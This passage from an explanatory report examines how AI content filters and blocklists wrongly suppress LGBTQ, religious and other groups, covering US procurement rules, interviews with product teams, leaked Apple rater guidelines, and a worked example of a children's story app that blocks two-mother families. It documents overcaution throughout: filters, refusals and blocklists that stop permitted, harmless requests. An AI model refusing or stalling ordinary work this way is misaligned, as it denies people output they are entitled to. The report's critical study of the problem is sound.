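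Those tests include paired prompts, which have the weakness that Wang and colleagues describe. Paired prompts suit a request to praise one party and then the other. But a supplier that trained its model to give matching answers to questions about race or sex could pass the test and still fail the requirement for historical accuracy.

### Softer wording in 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for the whole government, drafted several versions of its own contract clause. In its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), GSA still named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideological dogma and asked contractors to make "commercial efforts" to comply. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*, the June draft removed that qualification, which made the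 duty stricter.

*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported complaints from Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others, including about the "unbiased AI principles". CGP (2026), a contractors' association, argued that most of its members use or adapt models that other companies own, and so can't guarantee that those models are neutral.

The final wording dropped most of the disputed language. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported on October 1 that the ban on building in "partisan or ideological judgments" was gone. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make models answer factual questions accurately and indicate uncertainty. The government can still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time. The clause took effect on October 19, with formal rulemaking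 to follow, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

The order and the budget office's guidance still apply despite the change. A day after the GSA clause took effect, a Pentagon official reminded purchasing staff in a memo that compliance was mandatory. The memo came with templates that individual offices can adapt to the risk of each purchase (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). One agency may therefore demand ideological neutrality from a supplier while another demands only factual accuracy.

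### Who is censoring whom?

Supporters of the order can point to a real failure by Gemini, which showed the public historically false images that Google called embarrassing and wrong. A government that pays for a research tool can reasonably insist on accurate answers and ask what the supplier has filtered. Trump made a broader case when he signed the order, saying that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", as Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reported.

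The case against the order rests on its definition of DEI. The requirement of accuracy and the ban on hidden political judgments would bind conservative and progressive developers equally, but the concepts listed as suspect are all progressive ones. A model might seem to break the rule by explaining unconscious bias to a federal employee, or by describing transgender people without treating their existence as a theory. A cautious supplier could avoid that risk by having its model say less about these subjects, as Zo did with religion. The order also condemns the suppression of facts about race and sex, so it gives such a supplier no good excuse, but a supplier is much less likely to lose a contract over a missing answer than over an offending one.

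This outcome is less likely because the budget office omitted "such as DEI" and GSA retreated to factual accuracy. It is still possible because the order's definition remains in place and officials decide what counts as ideological content.

Advocacy groups have also made demands. In June 2026, GLAAD, an American organisation that campaigns over how the media portray LGBTQ people, issued a framework called *Build for Everyone*. Critics can in turn accuse any group that issues such a framework of censorship, arguing that it is asking companies to suppress one view of sex and gender.

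How fair that charge is depends on the demand. Asking a company to stop blocking "lesbian", or to have its model draw a transgender man at a corporate event without nudity, takes nothing away from anyone else. Asking it to make the model refuse every argument that sex matters more than gender identity in sport would silence one side of a current political dispute. The choice of pronoun for a transgender person, when the user hasn't specified one, falls between these cases. Using the person's own pronouns follows ordinary courtesy and the preference of nearly all the people Bennett and colleagues interviewed about image descriptions, but some users will regard it as taking sides. Avoiding pronouns altogether, as Gmail did, would not satisfy either group for long.

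## How product teams reach these decisions

Governments and campaigners can pressure a company, but the decision to block a particular word usually falls to a few employees, such as the 15 or so engineers and designers who worked on Smart Compose's pronouns. Since 2018, researchers have interviewed well over a hundred people in such jobs. The interviews were mostly about fairness in general, but they help explain why a team might block a word and then leave the block in place for years.

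### Who takes part and what starts the process

A product manager decides what a feature should do and when it is ready for release. Engineers build the filter and measure its errors, and designers study how people use the product. Policy staff write the rules on acceptable content, while lawyers advise on legal risk. Outside raters, who usually work for contractors, score the model's answers against written instructions.

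For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, in jobs ranging from engineering and law to marketing. When so many departments are involved, it can happen that none of them takes responsibility for a problem. One interviewee said that questions about unfairness led to the question "Whose job is this?"

The process often starts with a complaint. Holstein, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at ten major companies, then surveyed 267 others. Interviewees often said their teams had learned of serious problems from customers or, worse, from the press. One software engineer said you find out "if someone raises hell online". The same companies did look for security flaws before anyone complained.

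Some teams test for unfairness before release. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teaming, describes how lists of risks guide which harms testers look for and which groups of users they consider. A tester whose list contains only offensive outputs has no reason to check whether the product can write about a Muslim family.

### Why a team might block first

An engineer can add a word to a blocklist in minutes, but finding out why a model produces bad outputs takes much longer, and more training data may not help. One developer who worked on image captions told Holstein and colleagues that it could take two weeks to learn whether the team had collected enough data. The developer had also seen fixes improve the measurements while making the product worse for some users.

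To avoid such surprises, several teams made many small "band-aid" fixes instead of addressing the cause. Some of these fixes censored particular outputs, or the replies to particular inputs. Interviewees reported that this censoring sometimes harmed certain groups of users, which is the most direct evidence from inside companies that a quick block can introduce new unfairness.

The captioning developer's team found that its software labelled women doctors "nurse". The team replaced both "nurse" and "doctor" with "healthcare professional", which ended the stereotype. But the new captions didn't identify any woman as a doctor either.

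Speed matters to managers too. Madaio, Stark and colleagues worked with 48 practitioners from 12 companies for *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020). One practitioner said, "I get paid to go fast", and explained that competitors released something every week.

Interviews and incidents such as the gorilla label suggest that teams usually block first, but they don't prove it. About a fifth of Holstein and colleagues' survey respondents, roughly 56 people, were on teams that had tried to fix a fairness problem. Of these, 73% said their team had collected more training data, the most common remedy. The survey didn't establish which remedy teams tried first.

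### Disagreement over what is fair

*Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2021) is based on interviews and workshops with 33 people from ten teams at three technology companies. One team built software to detect fraudulent money transfers. The fraud specialists wanted a strict model, while the business side wanted one that didn't flag almost every client. A team member said the dispute "came close to becoming a literal fight". The business side won, and the people whose transfers the software might wrongly flag took no part in the decision. A team building a content filter can just as easily leave out the writers whose harmless stories it blocks.

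The teams also struggled to decide which groups to test first. One participant suggested multiplying the severity of a harm by the share of users affected. By that method, a harm of severity 2 to 50,000 people scores 100,000, while a harm of severity 9 to 5,000 people scores 45,000. A small group would therefore be tested first only if its problem were far more severe. Another participant pointed out that poor results for British English had been quick to fix, even though such software serves other groups worse than British speakers.

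Users may have their own idea of fairness. A search team told Holstein and colleagues that it had tried to vary the image results for "CEO", which mostly showed white men. Many users in the team's studies disliked the thought of the company "manipulating" results, because they saw image search as an objective view of society.

In interviews and workshops with 23 practitioners, most of them at large companies, one participant found that some coworkers didn't know AI systems could cause representational harm. A product manager in the same group got engineers' attention by scoring each feature from 1 to 10, since engineers dislike low scores. Several participants doubted that such numbers captured what mattered. A culture that relies on scores probably favours problems that are easy to count, so teams would score wrongly blocked sentences long before they scored missing characters.

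*Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), based on 26 interviews across 23 countries, found that teams still need to agree on what fairness means. Most participants worked in teams of 4 to 12 people, so companies with dedicated ethics staff may do better. Participants may also have overstated their efforts, because few people want to seem indifferent to fairness.

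### Missing data on the people affected

To compare error rates across groups of users, a team has to know who belongs to each group. Privacy rules often prevent teams from collecting that data. One participant in *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* doubted that the company had any approved way to do so. Some teams considered asking their colleagues to volunteer personal details, but a scientist on a text prediction team pointed out that this would cover only "people who type like us".

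The other option is to guess people's identities. A data scientist told Holstein and colleagues about a tool that estimated people's sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses. The data scientist's team decided not to use it, partly because it was "buggy". Sexual orientation would be even harder to guess, and a list of guesses could endanger the people on it.

Template sentences avoid much of this difficulty because they require no personal data. But to test how a filter treats the way members of a group write to each other, the team also needs real text from people who have agreed to share it.

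Teams that have money and consent may still lack knowledge. The captioning developer in Holstein and colleagues' study worked on a tool that also misidentified celebrities from some countries. The developer knew what Beyoncé looked like but wouldn't have recognised a Taiwanese star, and so couldn't have chosen better pictures of one. Similarly, a team with no Muslim members could fail to notice that its filter blocks an ordinary word for prayer.

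### Fairness work in spare time

Eleven of Rakova and colleagues' 26 interviewees did this work on top of their official jobs. Several companies set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were close to release. Volunteers sometimes risked their careers by doing this work, and they had trouble getting credit for it in performance reviews.

Employees who speak up can also become unpopular. One participant in Madaio and colleagues' study felt like an "annoying squeaky wheel" because the development process had no designated point for raising such concerns. Many participants hoped a checklist would provide one, although some feared that teams would tick the boxes and stop thinking.

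One of the 23 practitioners, a data scientist, worked at a company that had repeatedly rejected a fairness checklist. The data scientist's team instead added the checklist's questions to a privacy form that everyone already had to complete before a launch. This worked because the company took privacy seriously, but the data scientist doubted it would last without more support from senior managers.

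*Organization Matters* summarises earlier research in which managers overlooked much of this work and practitioners from minority groups did a disproportionate share of it. *Accessibility people, you go work on that thing of yours over there* (2025) draws on interviews with 25 people at a large software company about disability in generative AI products. Its title suggests how a company can leave a whole group's needs to a few specialists while everyone else carries on as before.

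These volunteers probably care more about fairness than their colleagues do, since people who care about it are more likely to agree to an interview. Even in Holstein and colleagues' anonymous survey, only 21% of respondents said their team gave fairness at least a lot of priority, and 36% said their team gave it none.

### Why offensive outputs get more attention

A team mostly responds to the errors it hears about. The number of complaints depends on

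complaints = errors × chance that someone reports each error

Suppose a filter lets through ten offensive stories a month and wrongly blocks 1,000 harmless ones. If users report half of the offensive stories but only one in 1,000 of the wrongful blocks, the team gets about five complaints about offence and one about blocking. A stricter filter that let through half as many offensive stories but wrongly blocked twice as many harmless ones would reduce total complaints from six to four or five. The team would think the product had improved, although it now blocked another 1,000 harmless stories a month.

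These numbers are invented, but there is good evidence that publicity influences priorities. Rakova and colleagues found that catastrophic media attention was among the most common reasons companies acted. Some interviewees used this by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out. One circulated screenshots of bad outputs to win support for a fix. In *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, a chatbot developer described trying to catch offensive replies before users could post them, and someone on another team imagined each failure as a newspaper headline.

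Holstein and colleagues' evidence on this point calls for some caution, because they deliberately contacted teams whose products had already had bad press, and such teams would naturally talk about journalists. Most of the other interviews also took place before chatbots became common.

A screenshot of an offensive output may not reliably lead a team to assign someone to fix it by a deadline, since Rakova and colleagues found that even known problems could end up being nobody's responsibility. None of these studies measured how often users report missing outputs. Users must report them less often when they can't tell that anything is missing, but they can see a refusal and complain about it. Google acted within weeks when screenshots of Gemini's pictures and refusals spread, but bisexual campaigners spent years complaining about a blank list.

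### Written rules and Apple's raters

Companies also write down how a model should behave, which can make their decisions more consistent. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec barred hateful content directed at protected groups, but it also barred models from avoiding topics in a way that could, at scale, shut some viewpoints out of public life. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models treats needless refusals as a real downside. Both companies revise these documents, and anyone can compare the published versions. But the rules cover only the model's behaviour, so a business that builds an app on the model can still add a blocklist.

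Apple's instructions for the contractors who judged its models' answers became public through leaks. About 200 people did this rating work in Barcelona for Transperfect. In 2025 Politico compared two versions of the instructions, one from 2024 and one that Apple issued in March 2025, two months after President Trump took office. 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes* summarises the findings.

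According to Politico, the new version dropped sections on "intolerance" and "systemic racism". It added diversity policies, vaccines, elections and several disputed territories to a list of sensitive topics that already included LGBTQ+ rights and gun control. MobileSyrup (2025) reported that the new version classed diversity policies as controversial but still treated discrimination as harmful.

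Apple called claims that it had changed its approach or policy "completely false". It said it regularly updated its topics, but didn't deny the particular edits. Transperfect said it had received more than 70 updates in a year, none of which changed any policy. AppleInsider also argued that revised guidelines don't amount to a new policy. An earlier leak supports the claim that revisions were routine. Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Intelligence Raters Guidelines Leaked* (2025) described a manual of about 170 pages, with one version released in September 2024 and the next in November. This manual may not be the document Politico saw.

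The dispute is partly about the word "policy", since a change to the instructions can matter whatever the company calls it. Raters' scores help developers decide which answers a model should give. If raters mark down direct answers on a "sensitive" topic, the model may learn to say little about it, even without a blocklist. But the "sensitive" label could also lead raters to reward careful, accurate answers. Politico compared the instructions, not the model's answers before and after the change, so its report can't show which happened. It also can't show that Apple acted to please the president. The March revision came four months before the order on "woke" AI, so it wasn't a response to the US rules for government suppliers.

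Apple's published principles include the goal of "representing users around the globe authentically", as quoted by Dataconomy. A rater needs more specific guidance, such as whether to prefer a story that mentions a character's two fathers or one that leaves them out.

Raters may have little time to think about each answer. In *This is Capitalism* in 2026, Luciana, an annotator on Apple projects in Spain, described monotonous work and impossible productivity targets. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, records similar complaints from American data workers about time pressure and unclear criteria. A hurried rater with vague instructions will probably prefer whichever answer seems least likely to cause trouble.

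Political pressure can also affect the research that would reveal missing groups. Woo reported in *Google Strips DEI Language From Some Internal Research Studies* that Google employees told staff who studied users of its devices either to remove language about diversity, equity and inclusion or to restrict access to their documents. The staff received a list of such words. This account comes from one person with direct knowledge of the instructions, and it concerns documents, not products. Still, a designer would have more trouble finding a colleague's study of how a product serves disabled users if the study had to avoid the usual terms.

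### Working through one decision

A hypothetical app writes bedtime stories for children aged four to eight. When a parent asks for a story about a girl who goes camping with her two mothers, the app suggests trying a different idea, and the parent complains.

The product manager asks an engineer to find the cause. The software has a rule that blocks any request or story containing "lesbian" or "gay", or the word "two" shortly before "mothers", "mums", "fathers" or "dads". Eight months earlier, someone had tricked the app into writing a sexual story about two mothers and posted a screenshot. An engineer added the rule that evening, and nobody has reviewed it since.

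The team starts by measuring the harm. It writes 200 harmless plots and makes four versions of each, with a different kind of family in each version, for a total of 800 requests. The wording varies, because some families say "two mums" and others "Mummy and Mama". The team also writes 100 requests that the app should refuse, including sexual ones and ones that ridicule same-sex parents.

| Family in the request | Harmless requests | Blocked | False positive rate |
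|---|---|---|---|
| Mother and father | 200 | 2 | 1% |
| One parent | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| Two mothers | 200 | 124 | 62% |
| Two fathers | 200 | 90 | 45% |

The overall rate is 27.5%, so the suppression ratio for two mothers is 62 / 27.5, or about 2.3. This understates the problem because half of the test requests are about same-sex parents. If, in ordinary use, 2% of harmless requests mentioned two mothers, 1% mentioned two fathers, and the app wrongly blocked 1% of the rest, the overall rate would be about 2.7% and the ratio about 23.

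The engineer switches off the rule and runs the requests again. The app still blocks 14 of the stories about two mothers, so the moderation classifier must be at fault too. The team then compares four options.

| Option | Harmless two-mother requests blocked, out of 200 | Harmful requests let through, out of 100 | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the rule | 124 | 2 | None |
| Remove the rule | 14 | 6 | Minutes |
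| Apply the rule only when the classifier finds signs of sexual content | 18 | 3 | Two days |
| Retrain the classifier on harmless family stories, then remove the rule | 4 | 3 | Two months |

Someone also suggests changing "two mothers" to "parents" before the filter checks the request. That would lower the false positive rate, but the parent would get a story without the family she asked for.

Removing the rule lets through four more harmful requests, and a sexual story is a serious failure in an app for small children. Narrowing the rule avoids most errors of both kinds. The difference between two and three harmful requests could easily be due to chance, since three failures in 100 are consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 9%. The team therefore writes several hundred more harmful test requests before it releases the change. It also starts retraining the classifier.

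Meanwhile, the product manager pays eight families with two mothers or two fathers to try the app, and asks a child safety specialist to review the harmful requests. Madaio and colleagues' checklist recommends consulting both affected groups and experts, though most of their participants expected to lack the resources to do so. Teams also need to adapt general checklists to their product, since few would mention bedtime stories. Madaio, Chen and colleagues note in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* that such checklists can be too general for a team to use.

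The families notice that in several of the stories the filter allows, the second mother becomes an aunt or a friend, a change that the false positive rate doesn't measure. The engineer adds a check that both women are still the girl's parents at the end of the story. Madaio, Stark and colleagues note in *AI Fairness Checklist* that people often belong to overlapping groups, so the team also tests stories about Black and disabled mothers in same-sex couples.

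The app would be giving this story to a parent who asked for it, so the block isn't justified even if other parents don't want their children to read such stories. The team can separately consult a wider group of parents about whether two mothers should also appear when a request doesn't describe the family, but the repair doesn't need to wait for that.

Finally, the product manager puts her name on the rule, records why it exists and sets a review date in 90 days. Many of Madaio and colleagues' participants tracked measures such as speed and revenue after a launch, but not fairness, so she schedules fairness checks now. Each month she will read 100 randomly chosen stories that the rule has blocked. If she finds no harmless ones, the share of all blocked stories that are harmless is probably below 3%. The retrained classifier should be ready by the review date, and the team can then rerun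 all its test requests to see whether it still needs the rule.
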